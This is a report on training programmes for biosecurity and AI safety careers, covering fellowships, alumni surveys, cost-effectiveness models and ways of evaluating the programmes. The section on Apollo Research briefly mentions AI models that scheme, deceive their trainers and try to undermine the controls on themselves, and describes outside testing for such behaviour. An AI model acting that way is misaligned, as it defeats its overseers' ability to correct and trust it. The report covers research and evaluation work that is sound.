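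Open Philanthropy's biosecurity scholarships could cover tuition and living costs for a graduate degree, an internship at a think tank or a summer in a laboratory. They were for people whose main interest was catastrophic biological risk and its effect on the very long-run future, according to Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity Scholarships*. A doctor who mainly wanted to reduce deaths from seasonal flu would not have qualified. Open Philanthropy later replaced the scholarships with its general funding for career changes. The grant records don't show what the recipients did afterwards.

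The Council on Strategic Risks, an American policy institute, added a Fellowship for Ending Bioweapons, which, like ELBI, is for people with established careers. In *The Need for Biosecurity Education in Biotechnology Curricula*, Lee, Chen and Marwaha (2023) note that both fellowships draw people who have already shown an interest in biosecurity. Most students who use biotechnology in a laboratory may never take a biosecurity course. American graduate programmes that receive federal health funding must provide research-ethics training, which covers fabricated data and conflicts of interest but doesn't have to cover misuse of biology. Lee and colleagues want biosecurity added to ordinary science degrees, which would reach people who would never think to apply for a fellowship.

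### A syllabus on pandemic defence

BlueDot Impact's current course follows an imagined pandemic from prevention to recovery. The first unit covers the history of pandemics and biological weapons and how both might change. BlueDot's *Building a Pandemic-Proof World* sets out the other five units. In most of them, participants read an overview and then choose one topic to study for about another hour. An earlier outline, in BlueDot's *Preventing Engineered Pandemics*, included an optional two-hour introduction to biology for people who had never studied it.

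The second unit is about preventing engineered pandemics. Participants can choose to study the screening of synthetic DNA orders, the rules for risky laboratory research, or safeguards that stop AI models from helping people make weapons. Screening, the subject of one of the Cambridge fellowship projects, could stop an attack because someone who has designed a dangerous virus on a computer still needs physical genetic material to make it.

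The third unit covers early detection. Ordinary tests are designed to detect a particular germ, so they are of little use against an unexpected one. Metagenomic sequencing reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, such as sewage, and could reveal an unfamiliar pathogen before doctors notice a pattern among their patients. The other options are monitoring systems in particular countries and rapid tests for individuals.

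In the fourth unit, participants learn how to block transmission before a vaccine exists. Protective equipment matters most for the workers who supply food, water and electricity, because a severe pandemic could do much of its damage by keeping them at home. Participants can also study how to make buildings safer. These measures work against many airborne germs, so governments can prepare them without knowing which one will come.

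The fifth unit covers vaccines and drugs. During COVID, researchers learned to design vaccines within weeks, and testing became the slow part. The options therefore include better clinical trials, financing and manufacturing, as well as faster research. In the last unit, participants choose a focus and write a one-page plan for their own work.

### Keeping dangerous information out

Information hazards, which are true information that could do harm if it spread, limit what biosecurity courses can teach through practical exercises. Participants at MLAB learned a good deal by training a language model to misbehave, but no responsible biosecurity course could ask beginners to make a virus more contagious.

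Organisers avoid spreading dangerous information largely through their choice of subject. Most of BlueDot's units are about defences, and the readings in its earlier course were already public. A participant can understand why companies should screen DNA orders without seeing a list of sequences that screening would miss. Research projects need more care because they may produce new information. The Oxford Biosecurity Group, which runs student projects, selects topics with a low risk of producing dangerous information, consults outside experts and interviews applicants. The Cambridge summer fellowship kept several of its 2022 talks offline, some because of information hazards, but published the one on DNA screening.

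Worries about information hazards may also have slowed recruitment. In an exchange recorded in *AIxBio looks pretty bad*, two people agreed that these worries had held back training in biosecurity. One added that the case for biology as a threat to human survival was not very compelling, perhaps because of secrecy. Biosecurity experts are least willing to explain the scenarios that worry them most, so newcomers have to take part of the case on trust, whereas newcomers to AI safety can read almost every argument for concern on a public forum.

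Someone else who knows both fields blamed bad decisions by biosecurity's organisers, and credited AI safety's growth to several years of hard work by a few people. Both explanations are probably partly true, but harder work would not have removed the need for a doctorate.

### Student project groups

*On-Ramps Into Biosecurity* is a guide by someone who studied molecular biology and still couldn't see how to get from hearing about biosecurity to working in it. It recommends 40 to 100 hours of project work as the missing step. By November 2024 it listed groups in Oxford, Cambridge, Wisconsin and the Nordic countries that offered such projects. Cambridge Biosecurity Hub used nearly the same format as Oxford, with seven-week projects at five to ten hours a week.

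The Oxford Biosecurity Group began in October 2023 with six projects. *Oxford Biosecurity Group* (Swan, Lin BL and C.K., 2024) reports that several were too broad. A team studying obstacles to disinfecting air with ultraviolet light ended up writing mainly about how the light damages materials, partly because its members were engineers and partly because others had dropped out. Where a team had no shared report to produce, some members hardly spoke to each other. People were more likely to stay when an outside organisation wanted the results, and the prospect of funding made less difference than expected. The group decided that all its next projects would have a partner organisation.

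In 2024, 51 researchers completed 14 projects. According to Oxford Biosecurity Group, one team tested how much biological knowledge it could get out of AI models, and OpenAI used the results in its safety evaluation of the model o1. That is an unusually concrete result for part-time volunteers. The organisers also judged 31 participants promising enough for further support, but this does not show what those participants went on to do.

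Oxford Biosecurity Group surveyed participants after each round. In the first 2024 round, 33% of respondents said it had made them more likely to go into biosecurity, and another 20% had decided to do more research. In the second round, respondents' average interest in a biosecurity career rose by 1.5 points, from about 6.9 to 8.4 out of ten, so most were already keen when they started. The median respondent had met three people in the field whom they would be happy to ask for a favour, slightly fewer than the four that remote fellows on the summer programmes reported. Every respondent promised to take at least one further step, such as applying for a job. The group's summary gives neither the number of responses nor the number who kept the promise.

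Some former participants went on to work at BlueDot, the sequencing company Oxford Nanopore or a non-profit they had founded, and others kept working with their partner organisation. The group would not share its full list for privacy reasons. In December 2024 it was trying to raise £13,300, the minimum it needed to run another round.

### New courses in 2025 and 2026

One of the Oxford organisers, Lin Bowker-Lonnecker, also led a four-week course called Introduction to Biosecurity. It grew out of a pilot in Oxford in late 2023, described in *Announcing New Biosecurity Interventions Syllabus*. Each week, participants spend an hour and a half reading and the same time discussing the material, about 12 hours in total. The organisers planned the first online version for 20 to 50 people, according to Manifund, and ran it in July 2025.

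A core team of three did most of the work, with help from facilitators and application reviewers. *Course Acknowledgements (July 2025 Iteration) and Substack Launch* thanks two former ELBI fellows, Ryan Duncombe and Greg Lewis, for advice on the content. It gives no results for participants. *Run a Local Version of the Introduction to Biosecurity Course* (Lin BL, March 2026) invites others to teach the course in person or adapt it to their own region.

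BlueDot relaunched its biosecurity course on a larger scale. It takes 30 hours, over six days or six weeks, and participants need no background in biology. BlueDot Impact's *Biosecurity* addresses computer scientists first, on the grounds that biological weapons are one of the main ways advanced AI could cause mass harm. It then addresses entrepreneurs, scientists and policy professionals. A course for these groups fits the job market better than one for undergraduates would, since most of these people already have a skill that employers want.

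BlueDot advertises its biosecurity course with a list of organisations where BlueDot alumni work. The list covers graduates of all BlueDot's courses, which is why it includes many AI safety organisations, such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research. Applicants can't tell from it how many biosecurity graduates found work in biosecurity.

Brown University's Pandemic Center started a year-long fellowship in 2024 that includes a placement for each fellow. The first eight fellows worked on subjects such as laboratory safety, access to diagnostic tests and the security of synthetic DNA (Brown University School of Public Health's *Building a Bench of Biosecurity Leaders*). Hosts included Gavi, which pays for vaccines in poor countries, and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention. The fellowship is now for rising African leaders, and fellows also receive a faculty appointment at Brown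 (Brown Pandemic Center's *Biosecurity Game Changers Fellowship*). Brown added an online course for African postgraduates in 2026 (Brown Pandemic Center's *Course Fact Sheet*).

Brown also holds a workshop in Washington for people considering careers in biosecurity policy. After the 2024 workshop, 76% of participants said they were more likely to pursue such a career, and 94% said they were more excited about contributing to policy, according to Brown Pandemic Center (2024). As with ARENA's last-day survey, participants may have been at their most enthusiastic when they answered. The question also didn't measure how much more likely they were to pursue such a career, so the 76% could include people whose plans barely changed.

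### What alumni lists can show

No published study follows the alumni of these newer courses and fellowships. The best substitute is ELBI's record of each class since 2017, which apparently lists members' employers when they joined. Andrew Snyder-Beattie was at Oxford when he entered the class of 2018. He later worked at Open Philanthropy, which says he was responsible for a $2.1 million round of early-career biosecurity grants. Michelle Rozo, from the same class, became vice-chair of the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. But Rozo was already a fellow in Congress in 2018, and a programme that accepts roughly one applicant in ten will have successful alumni even if its training has no effect.

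The lists also show that programmes share alumni. Genevieve Rogers joined ELBI's class of 2025 while working at the Defense Department as a Horizon fellow, so both programmes can count her career among their results. ELBI had more than 300 applicants for 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and more than 270 for 2026. These figures suggest that professionals value the programme, but they do not measure its effect on careers.

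Even a complete record of jobs would be hard to interpret for fellowships like this. The WHO's Western Pacific office trains epidemiologists who mostly work for governments in the region. It surveyed 53 former fellows in 2018, and *Strengthening national, regional and global health capacity* reports that 34 of them (64%) had the same employer as when they joined. Counting only career changes would make the fellowship look weak, even though 43 of the 53 were working on disease surveillance and risk assessment and 35 were managing outbreaks.

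## What surveys and career records across programmes show

A programme that follows only its own alumni can't easily separate its influence from that of a friend, a book or another programme. Open Philanthropy instead surveyed people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, asking them in 2020 and 2023 what had led them there. Christopher Clay later traced people from one fellowship to the next, and the Center for AI Safety tried to put a price on the research that student programmes produce. None of these projects compared participants with similar people who had missed out, so the results are much better evidence of what careers people had than of why they had them.

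### What people in the field credit

For the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy invited 242 people and 217 (90%) replied, about twice the response rate among MATS alumni in 2024. Respondents received $200, which they could give to charity, for completing a form that probably took around three hours. They were unusually well educated. Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, reported that 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities and that 39% had a doctorate or were working towards one.

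The form first asked people to name their four main influences in their own words. Roughly half of the 867 answers were clearly connected to effective altruism or related ideas. The rest included a supportive family and an open mind. Later the form listed 34 organisations, written works and meeting places, and asked how much each had helped.

The answers depended a good deal on how the question was asked. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second when its name was on the list, but 13th or 15th when people had to name influences unprompted. Rose looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about a fifth had named an organisation, work or group as a top factor early in the survey, then ranked a different one above it when they saw the list. If people are inconsistent about what influenced their careers, their guesses about what they would have done without a programme deserve even less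 trust.

Rose thought that most of the influences reported in the 2020 survey dated from 2015 to 2018. Most of the new programmes began later, so the survey is almost no help in judging them.

The 2023 survey is more useful. Its 329 respondents included staff at AI companies and at technical, policy and field-building organisations, and promising people early in their careers. According to Asya Bergal, 60% of them, without prompting, listed among their top four influences a programme or organisation that her team was funding.

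| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MLAB or REMIX | 7 | 2% |
| SERI MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals (online) | 5 | 2% |

The three entries at the bottom got 18 mentions between them, about half as many as Yudkowsky's writing. But these programmes were no more than about two years old, and some were tiny. Redwood's bootcamps had taken roughly 100 people, so their seven mentions equal about 7% of attendees. AGI Safety Fundamentals had admitted 510 people in its first two open rounds alone, so its five mentions equal about 1% of those. By this crude measure, a bootcamp place was several times more likely to matter a great deal than a place on the course. That is plausible, since the bootcamps involved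 weeks of full-time work in Berkeley, but Open Philanthropy may also have known more of the people who had been to Berkeley and therefore surveyed more of them.

University groups probably also received credit for some of the teaching. The table counts only the online course, so a person who did the same readings on campus would most likely appear under university groups. Adam, whose career Bergal describes, joined an AI Safety Fundamentals reading group run by Harvard's AI safety students and made most of his close friends there. He met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood at one of the group's retreats, applied to MATS, did the programme at Redwood and has worked there since. Someone with his history could reasonably credit the group, the readings, the retreat or MATS.

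Neither survey can show a programme's success rate. If six respondents name a programme that had 60 participants and six name another that had 600, the two look equally good in the table, though the first influenced a much larger share of its participants. They would still look equally good if the first programme's other 54 participants had left the field disillusioned, because Open Philanthropy did not survey people who had left. Rose admitted that the 2020 survey was mostly "data about success stories" and would miss anyone whom the community had driven away completely.

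Bergal draws the stronger conclusion that there are "easy-to-execute interventions that reliably influence people's career trajectories". The surveys are good evidence that programmes have influenced some careers, but not that they do so reliably. Some respondents may also have hoped for later funding from Open Philanthropy, which used the surveys to evaluate its own grants and in 2020 could see who had written each answer.

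### From one fellowship to the next

Clay went through the profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes. Six are in the table below. The other three, IAPS, Tarbell and PIBBSS (which brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety), each had 31 people or fewer in the records, too few for percentages to mean much.

| Fellowship | People in the records | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
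|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart Labs | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

139 people (21.5%) had done more than one fellowship. Eighty had done an earlier one and 72 a later one, so 13 must have done both. ERA's fellows were twice as likely to do another fellowship afterwards as to have done one before, while the reverse was true at MATS. ERA therefore seems to come earlier in people's careers, although both programmes reject nearly everyone who applies.

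Movement between programmes centred on MATS in technical research and on GovAI in policy. Thirteen people moved between MATS and SPAR, an online programme that pairs newcomers with research mentors. Nine moved between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA. In policy, 13 people moved between GovAI and ERA, nine between GovAI and IAPS, and seven between GovAI and Talos.

These links match the talent pipeline that organisers describe, but they involve few people. Even if all nine people who did both AI Safety Camp and MATS went to the camp first, they would make up only 4% of the MATS fellows in the records. Clay concluded that fellowships mostly recruit people who haven't done one before. Many of these recruits could still have taken an online course or belonged to a student group, so they aren't necessarily newcomers.

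Clay was more troubled by the people who did another fellowship afterwards, because none of the nine programmes is meant to be a big step up from the rest. One reader replied that some people need three months of pay and mentoring to change careers and others need six. The true share of people who do another fellowship is probably above 11.1%, since the records include people who were still in their first. These repeats inflate any total that a funder gets by adding up programmes' results, because ERA and GovAI, for example, can both count the same 13 people as successes.

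Clay also made a quick, rough estimate that 4.5% of the fellows, or about 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. Clay used AI tools to extract the data and sorted people's jobs without a written definition of AI safety work. The records also cover fewer than half of the roughly 450 people who had been through MATS by late 2025, and people who stayed in the field and have up-to-date public profiles may be easier to find.

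### Pricing a year of research

A count of people gives a professor and a part-time assistant equal weight. In *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023), the Center for AI Safety tried to address this with a unit called the quality-adjusted research year. One unit is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at their most productive. The work must be as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them.

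The Center then adjusts for everyone who differs from this standard scientist. It counts a professor as ten scientists, and an engineer or doctoral student as a tenth of one. For each participant it calculates:

role weight × ability × the sum, over a 60-year period, of (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

The Center does this twice, with the programme and without it. The difference is the programme's benefit.

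Its simplest example is an imaginary programme that spends $200,000 on ten students. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and working for 58 years. Without the programme, their research would have had no relevance to safety. Each student therefore adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years on average, and the ten together add 11.6, which is 58 research years per $1 million.

This example leaves out the time discount. The Center values research 20% less for each year it lies in the future, because it thinks early work shapes a young field more than later work. Others think the most useful safety research will need more advanced AI systems to study, in which case waiting does less harm or even helps. The discount makes a large difference for students, reducing the 58 years in the example to about three, and the figure of 58 per $1 million to about three as well.

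The same arithmetic explains the fall in Arb Research's estimate for AI Safety Camp. Sam Holton of Arb first assumed that a new researcher would do ten quality-adjusted years of research and cost the camp $30,000, which gives 333 quality-adjusted years per $1 million. A reader then pointed out that ten quality-adjusted years is impossible at a 20% annual discount, because 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on adds up to at most five. Ten calendar years of work comes to about 4.5 quality-adjusted years.

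| Assumption added | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|
| Ten full years per new researcher, at $30,000 each | 333 |
| Each later year counts 20% less | about 150 |
| Half the recruits become scientists, and the rest count for nothing | about 75 |
| Recruits take three years to start | about 38 |

Holton stopped adjusting the estimate at 75 and noted that a three-year delay would halve it. By then it had fallen by more than three quarters, though no one had learned anything new about the camp. At $12,000 per researcher, the bottom of Arb's main range, every figure in the table would be two and a half times as large.

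The Center's estimates per $1 million were 19 for its own ML Safety Scholars course, 140 for a student group at a top university and 340 for stipends that let undergraduates do safety research. The camp's 75 can't be compared directly with these figures, because the Center treats some safety topics as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness and Holton made no such adjustment. If the camp's recruits worked on those topics, the Center's weighting would raise 75 to 750.

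The Center called its inputs first-pass guesses, most of them second-hand and made after "a short moment of thought". It warned that results could differ a thousandfold between two reasonable views about which topics matter. One reader asked which numbers came from feedback surveys and which from the Center's own opinions, and the published model doesn't make this easy to tell. The model covers only technical research, so it would assign no value to a Horizon fellow's career in the Senate.

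Some of the results are hard to believe. The Center credited a $5,200 social event at a machine-learning conference with 150 research years, more than three times as many as it credited to a $9 million fellowship for high-school students. This is a better reason to distrust the Center's guesses than to hold more social events.

The model is still useful for finding out where people disagree. Changing the discount, for example, made little difference to how most of the student programmes ranked against each other. But a model like this can't be used to measure a counterfactual effect, because its user has to enter an assumption about what participants would have done without the programme.

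### What a comparison group would add

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, checked what 17 programmes had published about their results. They included MATS, ARENA, BlueDot Impact, AI Safety Camp, ERA and Horizon. None had published any comparison group, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims about careers. Thomas-Walters noted that Kairos, the organisation that runs SPAR, had just raised $50 million after what it called a "shallow retrospective" on around 80 people.

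Following rejected applicants would be the simplest improvement. For example, if a fellowship admitted 60 of its 560 applicants, a researcher could look up all 560 people's jobs two years later.

| Group (invented numbers) | Admitted and now in the field | Rejected and now in the field | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 45 of 60 (75%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 55 points |
| The 30 people closest to the line on each side | 21 of 30 (70%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 20 points |

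The 55-point difference is larger than the fellowship's effect, because the fellowship chose the strongest applicants, who would have done better anyway. Applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff should be much more alike. Among them, the fellowship seems to have raised the chance of entering the field by 20 percentage points, so it brought in about six of the 30 alumni just above the cutoff. The other 15 in that group who entered the field would have done so without it.

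A regression discontinuity study makes fuller use of application scores. The researcher plots all applicants' outcomes against their scores and looks for a sudden jump at the admission cutoff. Ability should rise smoothly with the score, so the programme probably caused any jump at that point. Some evidence suggests that small differences in scores mean little. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior AI safety researchers and later rated them again. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings typically moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale.

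A lottery would be even more convincing. The fellowship would admit its clear favourites, then fill the last 30 places by drawing names from 60 candidates it rated about equally. Because chance would decide who among the 60 got in, the researcher would not have to assume that people on either side of a cutoff were alike.

All these designs are limited by small samples. With 30 people on each side, the 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 24 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from about −4 to 44 points. If ten fellowships pooled their records and found the same percentages, the range would narrow to roughly 12 to 28 points. Few of these programmes could get a clear answer alone, which is why Thomas-Walters wants them to work together.

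The choice of cutoff also matters in a discontinuity study. In 2026, MATS let roughly the 600 top-scoring applicants to its empirical research track apply to mentors, but passing that cutoff only gave them the chance to compete for a place. If one in ten of the applicants just above it got in, and the fellowship raised the chance of entering the field by 30 percentage points for those who did, the jump at the cutoff would be only three points. Even 2,200 applicants are too few to detect that reliably. The mentors' final rankings would suit such a study better.

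Clay's records suggest that some rejected applicants join another fellowship. Comparing them with accepted applicants then measures how much better one programme is than another, which may be very little even if fellowships as a whole make a large difference. Rejection can also discourage people who would have carried on if they had never applied, which makes a programme look better than it is.

### Why nobody has done it

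Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to the audit that MATS mainly aims to get strong people into AI safety jobs as fast as possible, even if some of them would have entered the field anyway. This is a reasonable aim, and a researcher could test it in the same way, by comparing how long fellows and near-misses took to get their first job in the field.

Kidd had more practical objections to a lottery. The mentors are volunteers, and the best ones might leave if MATS assigned them people at random. Kidd also expects AGI within a few years, so one weaker cohort seems a large sacrifice for results that would take 6 to 18 months to arrive. These are serious objections to a lottery at MATS, but they don't apply to looking up the careers of people MATS has already turned down.

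Someone who works with ML for Good said that its bootcamp exists mainly for the best three people in a group of about 15, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined, and that a study of the 15th and 16th candidates would miss them. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to find their own way into the field, so the programme may make the least difference to them. Neither had data. A near-miss study would at least show whether a few more places are worth paying for, though it might not settle whether the programme should exist.

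Even a perfect study of applicants would not show whom employers would have hired instead. If a fellow gets a job that an equally good candidate would have taken, the field is no larger. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they fill a post, who else was a finalist and what they would have done without the person they chose.

Kidd said that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed reviews of MATS but never published them. They may contain better evidence than anything public, but outsiders can't check. The closest published attempt comes from a student group. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports that the scores of people admitted to the group's selective fellowship did not correlate with how involved they later became. The organisers knew of only about three rejected applicants who had become involved, and all three had reapplied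 and completed the fellowship. The organisers suspected that the fellowship was partly responsible. But a student group is unlikely to hear much about people it has turned away, and the study measured involvement in the group, not career outcomes.

Researchers in other fields have run stronger evaluations. Adhar, Odhiambo and Poensgen ran a randomised trial with the sort of ambitious applicants that AI safety fellowships attract. The programme they tested gives African students a mentor and pays their fees when they apply to graduate schools in economics. The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?* is closer to what Horizon or GovAI could do now. The Harvard researchers studied more than 2,000 applicants to four American public-service fellowships, comparing fellows with finalists who had not taken part. They used online career profiles,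 so they didn't need survey responses. They also measured how each group's employment changed over time, which removes any fixed difference between the groups.

In the year after the fellowships ended, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to have a government job. The gap then shrank but remained eight years after the fellowships began. Some fellows may have stayed in the office where their fellowship had placed them, though for a programme like Horizon's that would count as a success.

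In response to the audit, ML for Good published an assessment of its own results that it had already written for a funding application. The assessment included the response rate and full costs. It had no comparison group, but ML for Good plans to follow rejected applicants from its next cohort.

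## Effects on the field: new organisations, job shortages and staff for AI companies

Training programmes have some effects on a field that records of individual careers don't show. For example, an alum can start an organisation that employs dozens of people, or several hundred alumni can apply for the same job.

### Apollo Research

Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, or secretly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, was a MATS fellow in early 2023. He told Bergal that during the fellowship he concluded that the biggest danger was a model that behaves well only to deceive the people training it, and that nobody was building tests for this. *Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, beren and colleagues, 2023), published that May, describes an unusually large starting team, many of whom had already worked together.

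In 2024 Apollo Research tested OpenAI's model o1 before release and published what it calls the first evidence that leading models can scheme. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a public purpose as well as to profit. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its work was growing and would be hard to meet as a non-profit. Apollo had 19 staff in September 2025, according to Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, and its website now names 36.

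OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo as one of four outside groups that will examine OpenAI's models from inside the company. Six Apollo staff will spend four months there, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for attempts by models to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will also check whether training encourages such attempts and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice them. OpenAI sets the limits on their access but has agreed to let Apollo describe those limits publicly.

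### Several programmes, one organisation

Many programmes can claim some credit for Apollo. Hobbhahn's CV lists MATS, AI Safety Camp, an AGI fundamentals reading group, an introductory fellowship from the Center on Long-Term Risk and a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. MATS already listed Apollo among its alumni's organisations in 2023. AI Safety Camp also lists it, and once counted six of its alumni there, including two co-founders. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,178,700 for Apollo and also funded MATS.

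Lucius Bushnaq, a member of Apollo's starting team, first told the camp's organisers that three of his colleagues had attended, then corrected this to five. The organisers then checked LinkedIn and counted six in total. That number is probably out of date, because Bushnaq is no longer listed on Apollo's team page. Of the seven people who signed the launch announcement, only Hobbhahn and Jérémy Scheurer are still listed there.

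A funder who added up the programmes' lists would count Apollo at least twice, even if every claim were true. Suppose Hobbhahn would never have started Apollo without MATS, and would never have reached MATS without the camp. Removing either programme would have prevented Apollo, so each has a counterfactual effect of one organisation, and the two effects add up to two. If either programme would have been enough alone, removing just one would have changed nothing, so each has an effect of zero, even though removing both would have prevented Apollo. To value the programmes together, a funder has to estimate what would have happened without any of them.

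MATS reports that about 10% of its alumni from before 2025 have founded AI safety organisations. This is a share of people, so two alumni who founded one organisation together are both counted. The figure also doesn't show how many of the organisations survived or did useful work.

### How large the field is

The number of people working on AI safety has grown at least tenfold since 2017, but the estimates use different definitions.

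| Date | Estimated full-time workers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | A few dozen | 80,000 Hours |
| 2022 | 400 | McAleese |
| September 2025 | 1,100 | McAleese |
| Around the end of 2025 | 2,000 | BlueDot Impact |
| October 2026 | 2,000–3,000 | Dewi Erwan of BlueDot |

The field did not double in the last months of 2025. McAleese counted staff at organisations known for AI safety, so the count leaves out university researchers who do similar work under another name. It is also too high in places. Someone at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps only a quarter of the 25 people McAleese had counted there belonged on the list, and the research group Apart is listed twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other.

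McAleese's two totals imply growth of about 40% a year. Technical staff doubled from 300 to 600, while policy, advocacy and other non-technical staff rose from 100 to 500. Training programmes surely contributed, but their own figures aren't enough to measure how much. According to 80,000 Hours, nearly 1,000 BlueDot alumni work full time in AI safety. If 75% of the roughly 450 people who had been through MATS by late 2025 also do, that adds about 340, and the sum exceeds the 1,100 people in McAleese's 2025 count. Many people must be in both groups, and BlueDot's alumni must include people whom McAleese would not have counted.

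### What employers said they needed

MATS has twice asked AI safety employers whom they want to hire. It held 31 anonymous interviews in the winter and spring of 2024 for *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, which sorts researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next. Connectors think up new lines of research. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful managing people and projects.

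Safety teams at the big AI companies mainly wanted experienced Iterators to work through a backlog of experiments. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff most needed Amplifiers. Few wanted Connectors, because a small organisation usually exists to pursue its founder's idea and doesn't need a second founder. One reader compared asking employers about Connectors to asking a company how many chief executives it would like. Employers' answers can miss work that nobody is doing yet. Hobbhahn started Apollo because he thought nobody was testing for deception, so in 2023 no employer would have had a vacancy for what he went on to do.

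John Teichman of MATS held another 23 interviews in the last quarter of 2025. MATS Research reports that the scarcest people were now senior researchers who could supervise others. Talented juniors were plentiful, but a supervisor can take on only a few before their supervision gets worse. So even organisations with money to hire turned juniors away and looked for people who could work almost alone from the start. Employers put more trust in a reference from a researcher they knew who had worked with the candidate than in interviews, qualifications or publications.

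Policy employers wanted people who knew how government works. Many technically strong candidates could not say which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. MATS held fewer interviews on policy, so this finding is less certain, but it matches the reasoning behind Horizon's placements.

AI companies also need engineers to build safety methods into their products. They have to make a model's answers less harmful without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Outsiders can't practise this work, and the companies mostly give it to engineers they already employ. A fellowship is a better route to the companies' research jobs than to these engineering jobs.

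MATS concluded that fellowships matter a great deal to hiring because they let employers watch candidates for months, though it has an interest in that conclusion and chose whom to interview. Some employers criticised the current format, saying that three months is too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them screen four or five times as many people. Employers also asked for a standard written assessment from each fellow's mentor, which would take little effort to provide.

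### Finishing a fellowship without a job

The number of trained candidates has grown faster than the number of jobs. A spring 2026 estimate was that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish technical research fellowships that year. If the field had 2,500 workers and kept growing at 40% a year, it would add 1,000 jobs. Some fellows wouldn't compete for these jobs because they would return to a degree or do a second fellowship, but the rest would also compete with people who had never done a fellowship.

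Some of those competitors have decades of experience. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes interviews with 18 professionals trying to enter the field and seven people involved in hiring. One organisation received 670 applications for one post. Yet jobs stayed open for months, and some employers preferred an empty post to the risk of a bad hire. One senior applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Five of the seven people involved in hiring described questions about values that in practice tested whether applicants had been to the right events and knew the community's vocabulary.

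Most of the 18 professionals had come forward after reading an earlier article on the same subject, so they had probably found the process harder than other applicants had. Employers also had reasons for caution. One found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less relevant background excelled. Still, it is odd for organisations in the field to say they urgently need experienced people and then screen for signs that applicants already belong to it. A reader with more than 20 years in public health had heard from several people in AI safety that former government staff were too rigid for the work.

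MATS's interviews suggest that a mentor who will vouch for a fellow helps more than another course if the fellow finishes without an offer. This puts fellows at a disadvantage if their mentors were too busy to get to know them. Fellows interested in project management or government work may also face less competition than those who want to run experiments, though both usually require some experience.

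In 2023 MATS answered the complaint that there were too few jobs by pointing to alumni such as Hobbhahn, whose organisations hire others. It also argued that alumni who return to universities or industry are successes if they do more work relevant to alignment or gain skills for a later job. That is fair in some cases, but it is hard to say what would count as a failure by this standard.

### Staff for AI companies

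Critics worry that safety training programmes supply AI companies with researchers who make AI more capable, since that work needs the same skills as safety research, and so leave less time to make the technology safe. In the wider job market, CSET found about 1.6 million advertisements for AI development jobs in the United States between 2010 and early 2026.

MATS argues that most of its fellows would have worked in AI anyway. In 2023 the median fellow was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. The stipend is well below the pay for an industry internship and the application questions are difficult, which should also put off people who mainly want a well-paid AI job.

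Ryan Kidd says MATS's career records show eight alumni in safety jobs for each one in capabilities. The 2024 alumni survey implied a much higher ratio, about 35 to one, among people with jobs or internships. The career records may include people who would not have answered a survey, so eight to one is probably closer to the truth.

Kidd mainly argues that an extra researcher makes a bigger difference in safety than in capabilities because safety has far fewer researchers. A supporter illustrated this with invented numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each side, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1. In 2023 MATS thought one more safety researcher was worth 5 to 10 more in capabilities. Kidd now puts the figure nearer 100, though he doesn't think 10 is unreasonable. These estimates are guesses, but Kidd's argument doesn't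 depend on their accuracy. With eight alumni in safety for every one in capabilities, the programme would do harm overall only if the average capabilities alum did more than eight times as much harm as the average safety alum did good.

However, a better ratio may not make the world safer, because the extra 500 capabilities researchers in the example could bring dangerous systems closer, and a lack of time may limit safety research more than a lack of people. The comparison is also valid only if safety jobs make AI safer. One critic replied that methods for making today's models more reliable also make them more useful, which speeds up the industry, and that these methods may fail on systems much more intelligent than people. If so, some of the eight should be counted as capabilities researchers.

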